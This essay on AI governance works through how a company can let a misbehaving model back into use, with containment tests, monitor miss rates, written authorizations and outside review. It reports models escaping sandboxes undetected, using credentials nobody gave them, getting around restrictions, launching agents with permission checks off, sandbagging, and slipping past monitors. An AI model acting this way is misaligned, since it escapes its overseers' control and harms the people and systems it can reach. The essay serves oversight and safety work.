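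Anthropic's September investigation falls between them. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the company had held back. But when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their rate in real settings may be lower. Even so, a team with results like these could claim to have weakened the disposition, but not to have removed it.

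### Testing the containment

If the team can't show that the disposition is gone, the approver has to judge the safeguards, and the best way to test those is to attack them. Anthropic asks outside organisations to run such a test before they run hacking evaluations on unreleased models without the usual safeguards. The model tries to escape its sandbox under close supervision and without internet access, and is told to stop and report if it succeeds.

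A model that refuses to attack can spoil a test of whether a monitor would catch it. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, describes a UK AISI experiment with a monitor that could read a model's actions but not its reasoning. It reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2, running with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of all its runs. When it tried to leave the most weakly protected sandbox, it got out without raising an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape.

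The 45% is the right figure for judging containment, because a containment claim assumes the model will try to escape. The refusals are evidence about the model's disposition, and averaging them into the 45% would make a weak sandbox look stronger than it is. The results were better for tighter sandboxes, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps.

Access to the model's reasoning can help a monitor but may also mislead it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the summer's incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The monitors that read reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

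Models can also do more without writing anything down. In UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could do this only for problems that would take the student about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A team should therefore test its monitor on the model it wants to use, since last year's results may overstate how well the monitor works.

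Written instructions are the weakest form of containment. During its reruns, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. So a rule given at the start of a ten-hour run may have very little effect by the end.

After these measurements, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is "low", but describes such assessments as ultimately "a function of vibes". He is exaggerating a little, but a team can find a reason to accept almost any failure rate if nobody has set a limit, so the approver should set the maximum before the tests begin.

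### The least evidence for each outcome

The four possible outcomes need different amounts of evidence, because they expose the company and outsiders to different harm if the approver is wrong.

| Outcome | What the team must show | Least evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | The disposition is gone, or the original finding was mistaken | A supported explanation of the cause, and clean results on unfamiliar tests, with enough independent trials to rule out the old failure rate and similar results when testers suppress awareness of the test |
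| Restricted use | The safeguards will contain the disposition in the permitted work | An attack on the safeguards in the same set-up, a measured miss rate below a limit fixed beforehand, and good reason to think that staff could undo the harm from a miss |
| Study in isolation | The sandbox will hold even if the model tries to escape | A recent escape test by a model at least as capable, and confirmation from security staff that the sandbox has no route to the internet or to shared servers |
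| Retirement | Nothing about the model's safety | The original finding, and the lack of an adequate case for any other outcome |

Few teams could meet the standard for full use today. For a habit as rare as Mythos Preview's, they would need about 30,000 clean trials that resembled real work and that the model took to be real. Approvers should expect to refuse most requests for full use that come soon after a finding. The main exception is a mistaken finding, for example if an employee had in fact given the model permission. Because that concerns a single event, approvers may be able to settle it from the logs in an afternoon.

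Restricted use is a more realistic request, and it is roughly what OpenAI argued for with its long-running model. To meet the standard in the table, OpenAI would have needed to give the approver the number of replays and the miss rate, and to have someone outside the project assess the misses. It may have done all this internally.

If the model will only be studied in isolation, the team doesn't need to explain the disposition first, because finding its cause is the purpose of the study. The team must still be strict about the sandbox, and should test it by having the strongest available model try to escape, in case the model under study holds back.

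Retiring a model should not require proof that it is dangerous. If it did, a team could keep a model in use by producing inconclusive results. But deleting the weights destroys the best chance of finding out what went wrong, so before permitting it, the approver should have evidence that researchers have learned what they can from the model or that the company can't protect the weights from theft.

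## Writing the authorization: permitted uses, limits and expiry

When an approver lets a misbehaving model back into use, the evidence covers one version of the model, doing particular work under particular safeguards. Staff who hear only that the model was approved may start using it for anything. A written authorization limits use to that version, work and set of safeguards, and it can fit on one page.

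### What the document should contain

The authorization should identify the exact version of the model. A name like "Mythos Preview" covers many saved versions, and a few days of training can matter. The habits Anthropic removed from that model in February had appeared within three days. A company may also be using more models than outsiders realise. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains many exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that staff use one of them, Model 2, "heavily". The authorization should also list the system prompt and harness, since they can greatly change how often a model misbehaves.

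The authorization next states the finding in fairly general terms, because the wording will later determine what counts as a repeat. "The model opened the customer database on 2 February" is too narrow, whereas "When a task is blocked, the model uses credentials that nobody gave it" would also cover a different database.

The permitted uses should be a complete list, with everything else forbidden. A good reason for this, given in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), is that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Busy engineers can also get around unwritten restrictions. The authorization should still name the most tempting forbidden uses, so that nobody can claim to have misunderstood.

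The model's instructions should contain the same limits. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents, the description was false, which may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real.

The document should also list the systems and credentials the model can reach and state whether it may launch other agents. It should specify how much of the model's work the monitor reads, whether the monitor can block an action, and who reads the alerts. OpenAI varies its terms by model and activity. In August, it required its new monitoring for training and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended this requirement to every use with tools.

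The approver then has to write down how much risk remains. Anthropic requires its risk reports to analyse the risk left after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. An authorization needs the same two judgements about one model and one kind of work. It should preferably state the risk as a number, such as "no more than five attempts a week", because nobody can check the word "low" against what happens over the next month.

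The approver should sign by name, and anyone who disagreed should be able to add their reasons in their own words. Anthropic already sends internal criticism of a risk report to its board and trust along with the decision. Someone who writes a good dissent usually identifies the assumption most likely to fail, so they can also suggest an event that should cancel the permission.

### Ranking uses by the worst single act

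Anthropic's post on containment divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. An approver who knows that a model has a dangerous disposition should expect some failures. The possible damage is therefore the better basis for ranking uses from easiest to hardest to permit.

| Use | Worst single bad act | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Study in isolation | Misleads the researchers who are studying it | Usually, if the sandbox holds |
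| Coding with human review | Writes a harmful flaw that the reviewer misses | Often, once somebody finds it |
| Unattended coding | Deletes data or leaks a secret before anyone looks | Sometimes |
| Autonomous research | Falsifies a result that the company goes on to use | Only by redoing the research and everything based on it |
| Making training data or safety tests for a successor | Passes on its fault and hides it from the tests | Perhaps never, because staff may not find out |

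Companies' own rules partly support this order. In its April risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex work and people are heavily involved in reviewing what they do. The danger is greater if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as a senior engineer would. Anthropic's most autonomous internal agents work in a sandbox or under a classifier that can block their actions. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls matter because changing a single setting in a coding tool may be enough to let an agent work unattended instead of under review.

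Anthropic's policy requires risk reports to cover every internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research, but not every model that writes code. Anthropic expects the near-term danger of sabotage to come mainly from models used inside AI companies, where they could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. That is a good reason to put work on successor models at the bottom of the table, as the hardest use to permit.

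Hacking exercises don't fit the ranking well. The Hugging Face break-in began with one, although they look like study in isolation. Anthropic points out that these exercises reward persistence and working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. If a model has escaped from a sandbox before, the approver should rank a hacking exercise by what the model could do outside the sandbox, which makes it one of the hardest uses to permit.

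The ranking also misses harm that builds up gradually. Anthropic's list of ways a model could do serious damage begins with diffuse sandbagging, in which the model does slightly poor work across a large amount of safety research, but no single piece would look alarming. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. An approver could reduce the danger by limiting how much of the company's safety research depends on any one model.

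### A worked example

A hypothetical developer runs 200,000 agent sessions a week with its coding model. In February the model used a password it had found in a file to open a customer database. The team retrained it and then ran 3,000 independent trials without a failure, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. That would mean up to about 200 bad attempts a week, and a monitor that catches 95% of them would miss about 10.

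The true rate may be much lower, but the approver has no evidence of that yet. If the company cuts use to 5,000 sessions a week, it can expect at most five attempts a week, and the monitor would miss one about every four weeks. Limiting sessions is much easier than getting the same result at full use, which would take either a monitor that catches 99.875% of attempts or 120,000 clean trials with the existing monitor.

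This assumes the monitor is equally likely to miss any attempt. In practice, it may catch clumsy, harmless attempts and miss careful, damaging ones. If one attempt in 20 is serious, such as copying customer records, a monitor could catch all the trivial attempts, miss every serious one and still have a 95% catch rate.

| Sessions a week | Bad attempts, at most | Attempts missed | Serious attempts missed, if misses are random | Serious attempts missed, if the monitor misses only those |
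|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0125 | 0.25 |

At full use, the company would miss one serious attempt every two weeks in the better case and 10 a week in the worse one. With 5,000 sessions, it would miss about one every 80 weeks in the better case and one every four weeks in the worse. The team can narrow this range by staging attacks of different severity and reporting a separate catch rate for each level.

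The catch rate also applies only to sessions that the monitor reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentary, lists how much of its internal traffic Anthropic was checking after the event. When the model reasoned at length in common agent tools, one monitor read all of the output. Another read 25% of the most consequential actions from common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. If the imaginary developer's monitor read a random 25% of sessions, it would miss about 150 of the 200 attempts. Anthropic has since extended this kind of monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents.

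A session that a monitor flags may never reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review. The paper recommends that companies publish that figure and the share of model output they monitor. An approver should ask for both, unless the monitor blocks the action itself.

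Fewer sessions also make human review easier. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, staff would have about 2,000 false alarms a week at full use and about 50 at the lower level, which a small team could read properly.

### The resulting permission

The imaginary developer's approvers might write the following.

- Model: R3, checkpoint 41, with the coding prompt and tools of 22 February 2027.
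- Finding: when a task is blocked, the model has used credentials that nobody gave it.
- Permitted: writing code in a sandbox, for up to 5,000 sessions a week. An engineer reviews every change before merging it.
- Forbidden: everything else, including unattended coding, research, and work on training data, monitors or safety tests.
- Access: a copy of one code repository per session. No internet access, customer data or live credentials, and no launching other agents.
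- Monitoring: a monitor checks every action before it runs and can block it. Security staff read every alert within one working day.
- Risk accepted: up to five bad attempts a week, with one undetected in four weeks.
- Approvers: Anna Weiss, chief executive, and Tom Reid, safety officer.
- Dissent: the head of security wanted a limit of 1,000 sessions, because staff had tested the monitor mainly on clumsy attempts.
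- Ends: 28 March 2027, or immediately after a new version, a new tool, a tenfold rise in use, a monitor outage or a repeat of the behaviour.

The approvers banned live credentials because of the dissent. They can't rule out that the monitor misses the most serious attempts, so they removed the passwords and customer data that would make an attempt serious. An engineer might still merge code with a harmful flaw, but that is a smaller danger than another open database.

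### Choosing the end date

A pause should last until somebody ends it, but permission to use the model should have an expiry date and lapse unless renewed. The permission here lasts four weeks because the approvers were willing to accept one undetected attempt, and the calculated rate was 0.25 a week. With a better monitor or fewer sessions, they could have chosen a later date.

The company can enforce the expiry date by giving staff access keys for the model that stop working that night. Otherwise, enforcement depends on engineers remembering to stop using the model.

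By the end of the four weeks, the company would have records of up to 20,000 sessions of real work. If the monitor had checked them all and found no bad attempts, the upper bound on the failure rate would fall from 0.1% to about 0.016%, even allowing for the 5% of attempts that the monitor misses. The approvers could then permit about 30,000 sessions a week without accepting more bad attempts. This calculation assumes that the monitor doesn't systematically miss one kind of attempt and that the work stays much the same. The team also has a good reason to keep complete records, because they are its best argument for wider use.

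Renewal every four weeks means 13 decisions a year, and the approvers may start signing without reading. Requiring new figures in each renewal would help, because copying the previous calculation would then obviously break the rule. If the figures stay good, the approvers can lengthen the interval between renewals.

### Choosing the cancelling events

An end date deals with slow changes that nobody thought to report, while cancelling events cover changes that immediately make the approvers' calculation wrong. When a cancelling event occurs, the model should be paused again, and staff should not fall back on an older, looser permission.

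*A new version* cancels the permission because the team ran its 3,000 trials on checkpoint 41. Retraining might have made the model safer, but nobody can know that without testing the new version. This rule is stricter than a company would want for an ordinary model, whose small updates can share one approval.

*A new tool* changes the harm a model can cause. For example, a model that misuses passwords could use a web browser to log in to another company's systems. The tool may also create opportunities to misbehave that never came up in the trials.

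*A tenfold rise in use* can happen within the permission's limit on sessions, because a session can run for ten times as long or do far more work in the same time. The company should therefore also measure the agents' total working hours and the number of actions they take. A threshold of ten leaves room for busy weeks. At ten times the use, the approvers would have to expect up to 50 attempts a week, well beyond the risk they accepted.

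*A monitor outage* removes the 95% catch rate and is hard to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors' traffic carried a flag intended for internal use, which turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons. The flag also turned off the record of what those filters would have caught, according to ai.rud.is, so the lack of alerts looked like good behaviour. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A company could detect such an outage by sending a staged attack through the monitor every day and stopping the model if no alert arrives.

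*A repeat of the behaviour* needs a careful definition. The approvers already expect up to five attempts a week, so a rule that cancelled the permission after any attempt might end it within days. It would be better to cancel it if an attempt gets past the monitor, or if the monitor blocks more than 10 in a week. At a failure rate of 0.1%, more than 10 attempts would occur in less than 2% of weeks, so such a week would be good evidence that the rate is higher than the approvers believed.

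They also have to decide how similar the new behaviour must be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misconduct the company found after the summer's break-ins. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers them all much less severe than the earlier incidents and reports minimal real-world impact.

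If the finding is worded as "getting around a restriction to finish a task", then using a link shortener to do so would count as a repeat, even though it looks trivial next to a break-in. The approvers might reasonably let the model continue after reviewing the new incident, but they should make that decision themselves, because the team using the model will nearly always think the incident is different from the earlier one.

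Other events may belong on the list for particular models. OpenAI restricted its internal work with Astra because of the model's hacking ability alone. Discovering similar ability in a model with a dangerous disposition should cancel its permission, since any misbehavior it attempts could now do more damage.

### How a permission spreads without a decision

Anthropic's August risk report describes a case in which agents gained unrestricted access without anyone's approval. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent launched more agents with their permission checks turned off. The company's monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the new agents. Staff found out because one of the new agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

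Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Controls added later would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that any one mistake this stupid is unlikely, but some such mistake is bound to happen. This is a good argument for giving an authorization an end date as well as a list of events that cancel it. Nobody would have thought to include "old instructions turn off permission checks" in that list, but a renewal would have given someone a reason to read those instructions.

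Access can also widen through many small, sensible steps. Anthropic wrote in May that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. The company says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, and it may well be right. But when a model has a known dangerous disposition, a company should be able to give the date on which someone approved each increase in access.

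Without written limits, a company will struggle even to count violations. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained in a September letter to Amodei that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often its internal models had acted outside their "authorized container" in the past year. To answer, a company needs a record of what each model was allowed to do at the time.

The imaginary developer could lose control of its permission in much the same way if the approvers left out the end date and the events that would cancel it. In April, one team adds a web browser so that the model can read documentation. In May, engineers switch to a newer checkpoint with the same name. Other teams hear that R3 "has approval", and use climbs to 50,000 sessions a week, although the monitor can still read only 5,000.

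At the old failure rate, the model could now make up to 50 bad attempts a week and the monitor would miss about 45 of them, while the approvers had accepted one miss in four weeks. The old rate is no longer reliable, because nobody has tested the new checkpoint, and the browser gives the model a way to reach other companies' systems. None of the teams had asked the approvers about any of these changes.

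## Checking the decision afterwards

The imaginary developer's use of the model could drift for months from what was approved because nobody compared the two. The approvers shouldn't make that comparison alone, since they would be checking their own decision. Directors, other employees, outside reviewers and the public can all help, but they see different parts of the record, usually after staff have resumed using the model.

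### Who sees what

Anthropic sets out in its Responsible Scaling Policy who receives its risk reports.

| Who | What they receive | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | The report, the executives' decision and internal criticism, soon after approval | Overrule the executives, using a board's ordinary powers |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same documents, and regular briefings | Demand an outside review |
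| At least 200 employees | The report with no redactions | Report a suspected breach of the policy |
| Other staff with regular clearance | The report with minimal redactions | Report a suspected breach of the policy |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | The report with only legally necessary redactions | Publish their criticism |
| The public | A redacted report every three to six months | Criticise it |

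At both Anthropic and OpenAI, only the board can reverse a decision. The report that Anthropic gives to those checking the decision covers its models in general, so the decision on one misbehaving model might take up a single paragraph.

Outside reviewers usually come in late. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so the directors could have the report for five weeks before receiving the reviewers' criticism. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. It currently has to commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Anthropic warned in November that it might soon cross that threshold.

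Employees are probably best placed to notice a problem because they can see what the model is doing. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026, Anthropic also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

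The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves the use of models, is one of the people who can receive these reports. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the CEO, the other approver. A report must also allege a breach, so an engineer who thinks that a restart was reckless but that the approvers followed the rules cannot report it through this process.

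The same limit applies to the outside compliance review that Anthropic commissions about once a year, which covers procedure but not whether the decisions were good. Procedural checks do find lapses. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. Reviewers checking procedure would find it much harder to conclude that the chief executive had approved something unwise.

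### Anthropic's publication rules

Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a single model, without waiting for the next full report, in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose risks, from serious misalignment or automated research, that significantly exceed those it has analysed, in which case it must publish within 30 days. Only the second case can apply to a model that Anthropic never releases, such as the Model 2 that its staff use heavily.

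The 30-day period for publishing starts when Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly higher than before, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. For example, staff might discover on 1 March that a model has been hiding its edits. If Anthropic makes the determination that day, it must publish by 31 March, but if it investigates for two months and decides on 1 May, it has until 31 May. If it instead concludes that the model is no worse than Mythos Preview, whose risks it has already described, it does not have to publish a separate analysis.

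When Anthropic decides between risk reports to use a qualifying model internally, later reports must discuss that decision, including how Anthropic made it and whether it still seems reasonable given new information. This is a real review, and other companies could usefully copy it. But the rule covers decisions to "internally deploy" a model, and Anthropic could argue that returning a paused model to use is not a new deployment.

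The discussion may also come late. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may follow six months later. A decision made the day after that date might therefore not be made public for about seven months, by which time a four-week permission would have come up for renewal seven times.

A company could remove much of this discretion by starting the 30 days when staff obtain the evidence, roughly as New York's incident-reporting rule does. It could also require the approver to record in the authorization whether the finding calls for a public analysis, so that the record shows who made that determination and when.

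### The dispute over Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic put version 3.0 of its policy into effect and published its first risk report under the new rules. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview as an agent the same day, but the report did not discuss the model. Anthropic published its analysis of the model's alignment risks 42 days later, on 7 April, when it announced the model.

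An online post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic may have broken its policy in two ways. The stronger claim concerns outside access. Version 3.0 of the policy required an analysis when Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and in the system card Anthropic treated the April release as the trigger. But Anthropic said in its announcement that many of its launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

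The post's author sees no principled reason why giving access to about 40 more organisations in April should count as public deployment if the partners' earlier access did not. The partners included Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, so a misaligned model could have done a lot of damage through them. Anthropic could answer that a small, unannounced research programme is not "public" in the ordinary sense. That reading is reasonable, but it would let a company give a model to very important customers without publishing anything.

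The allegation about internal use depends on when, if ever, Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

| When Anthropic might have made the finding | Deadline for the analysis | Was 7 April in time? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when internal use began | 26 March | No, it was 12 days late |
| 8 March | 7 April | Yes, on the last day |
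| After 8 March, or never | Later than 7 April, or none | Yes |

Anthropic's own documents partly support the critics. The company wrote that the model's abilities and possible differences in alignment could "significantly affect our previous risk assessment", and it rated the risk from misalignment as higher than for earlier models. But it rated that risk as very low, and a small increase in a very low risk may not be "significant". It is also unclear whether the company had used the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which would have brought the model under the rule automatically.

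The author put the question to Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, and it answered that the policy had probably required an analysis. The author was less convinced and called this charge unclear, so the post's title is firmer than its argument about internal use. An outsider can't take the question much further without knowing when Anthropic made its determination.

The shared date in February is weak evidence that Anthropic tried to keep the model out of the risk report. The date looks odd because version 3.0 also required a risk report to cover any qualifying model already in internal use when the report came out, but Anthropic could have avoided that requirement more safely by starting internal use a day later. The 24-hour review had also missed the worst behaviour, so the company may honestly have seen no reason to include the model.

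Anthropic has since changed the wording in a May update that "refines" the rules for separate analyses. The test is now whether a model's risks significantly exceed those of every model already analysed in public. This settles the argument over "significantly", which now plainly refers to the size of the increase. It also makes it easier to avoid publishing a separate analysis. Anthropic has described Mythos Preview's misbehaviour at length, so a later internal model that behaves equally badly might not need its own.

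The July version added a rule that a report describes the situation as of a chosen date. A model that staff first use on publication day can now be left for the next report, unless the 30-day rule applies sooner. The policy still doesn't define public deployment or set a deadline for the determination.

A 12-day delay would have done little harm in itself, and the author calls much of the dispute nitpicking. The author worries more that a company unable to follow its own checklist for publishing a document may not follow one that requires it to stop.

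### If the best models stay inside

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model when it is released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies have been debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. Some people want to stop training new models altogether. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who describe the strongest unreleased models as difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests.

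Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources are unnamed and the article gives no count for either view, so it shows that some of the people who know these models best don't trust the approvers, but not that most staff feel this way. A company can survey its staff to find out how widespread this distrust is, and directors should see the results before they accept the executives' account of a restart.

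Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow more work on security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases would protect customers but lengthen the period of purely internal use, when outsiders see the least.

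If companies kept their best models in-house, they would stop publishing system cards for the models that matter most. Reports on internal use, outside inspections and employees willing to complain would have to replace those cards.

### What outside reviewers have examined

In the first half of 2026, METR studied the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used these models. One question was whether agents could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission, which METR calls a "rogue deployment".

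METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so it did not intend this conclusion to hold for long.

The study's design suits internal use well because a periodic assessment doesn't depend on anything being released. METR thinks assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model when it goes public. But METR assessed the general danger at four companies and did not review a decision to let a particular model back into use.

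The investigation of the Hugging Face incident came closer to checking such a decision, because it dealt with models that OpenAI had stopped and restarted. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt explains that they agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether they hid it. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July.

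That period includes the restart of 7 July, but none of the seven questions covered who had approved it or why. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the specific prompt it gave the agents. An outsider needs the prompt to judge a restart, because a model's set-up can greatly change how often it misbehaves.

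The investigators had good access within their limits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. When they objected that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack.

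OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it had agreed that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They were also able to state that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Other reviewers should ask for the same terms so that readers can tell whether a redaction matters.

The investigators acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Any reviewer who depends on an invitation faces the same pressure. A standing agreement that lets reviewers inspect every restart would reduce it, because the company could no longer decide case by case whether to let them in.

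Reviewers can also check whether a company is hiding too much. METR (2025) compared the public and private versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. A year later, METR's assessment of research at Anthropic was published without most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The two cases differ in subject, but they show that a good experience with one report doesn't guarantee a good experience with the next.

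### What a company should disclose

Researchers have proposed two main ways to give outsiders more information. Maheshwari and colleagues designed their risk reports on internal models to satisfy regulators in California, New York and the EU at once. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that a company could publish in a system card or give to regulators in confidence.

Several items on that list would help someone check a restart. A company would disclose how long its models work without human direction, what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews, and how it has tried to fool its own monitors. It would also disclose which worrying behaviours it looks for, what it plans to do when it sees one, and how it reviews its practices after an incident. The list does not include who approved the use, so an outsider could receive every item and still not know whom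 to hold responsible.

The main objection is that disclosure helps competitors and attackers. Competitors could learn how a company organises its research, and might speed up their own if they saw the company suddenly shift computing towards internal use. Attackers could study the safeguards, and so could a misaligned model. For example, if a company publishes that its monitor reads only a small share of some kind of traffic, later models may learn this from their training data.

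Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or to reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise reserve information about insider threats mainly for regulators. Neither approach can do much to reduce the risk of embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may find a company's practices concerning, but argue that the company is better off learning this before an accident.

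These objections apply much more to some details of a decision about continued use than to others. A monitor's blind spots are sensitive, but publishing the approver's job title, the date of the decision, the outcome and the expiry date would give an attacker almost nothing. A company that withholds even these details needs some reason other than security.

An internal audit team avoids most of the secrecy problem because its members already work for the company. Banks have long had such teams, which usually report to a committee of the board so that the managers they examine can't suppress their findings. At an AI company, the auditors would compare each authorization with the access logs and monitoring records. The White House accord already calls for an internal team to check that monitoring works, and a company could have that team audit authorizations too.

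The auditors should select decisions at random, because a project team will offer its tidiest files. They don't need to examine every decision. Suppose a company has 40 permissions in force, and staff have exceeded the limits on 10 of them. An auditor who picks eight permissions at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of those 10.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, and the public never sees their work. Outsiders could make up for this by rechecking a few of the audited cases from the original logs. If their results differed from the auditors', the board would know not to rely on the rest of the audit.

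### Questions for the reviewer

A reviewer has to distinguish a bad decision from bad luck. An approver who accepted the risk of one undetected attempt in four weeks, based on good evidence, has not necessarily made a mistake if that attempt happens. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the approver knew on the day of the decision, and can't reliably reconstruct this from an account written after an incident. The reviewer should be able to answer the following questions from the record, without interviewing anyone.

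- Who approved the use, on what date, and did the company's framework give them that power?
- What did anyone in the company then know about the model's behaviour, and how much of it reached the approver?
- Did the team claim that the disposition was gone or that the safeguards would contain it, and what were the test results, including the failures?
- Who objected, and how did the approver answer them?
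- Which version, tools and tasks did the permission cover, and do the access logs match? (At the imaginary developer, this would have exposed the web browser and the new checkpoint.)
- How many bad attempts has the monitor caught since, and is that more than the approver accepted?
- Did anything happen that should have cancelled the permission, and how long did the model keep running afterwards?
- When did the company decide whether it had to tell the public or a regulator, and who decided?
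- If the board reversed the decision tomorrow, could staff find all the code, data and test results that the model has produced since its return?
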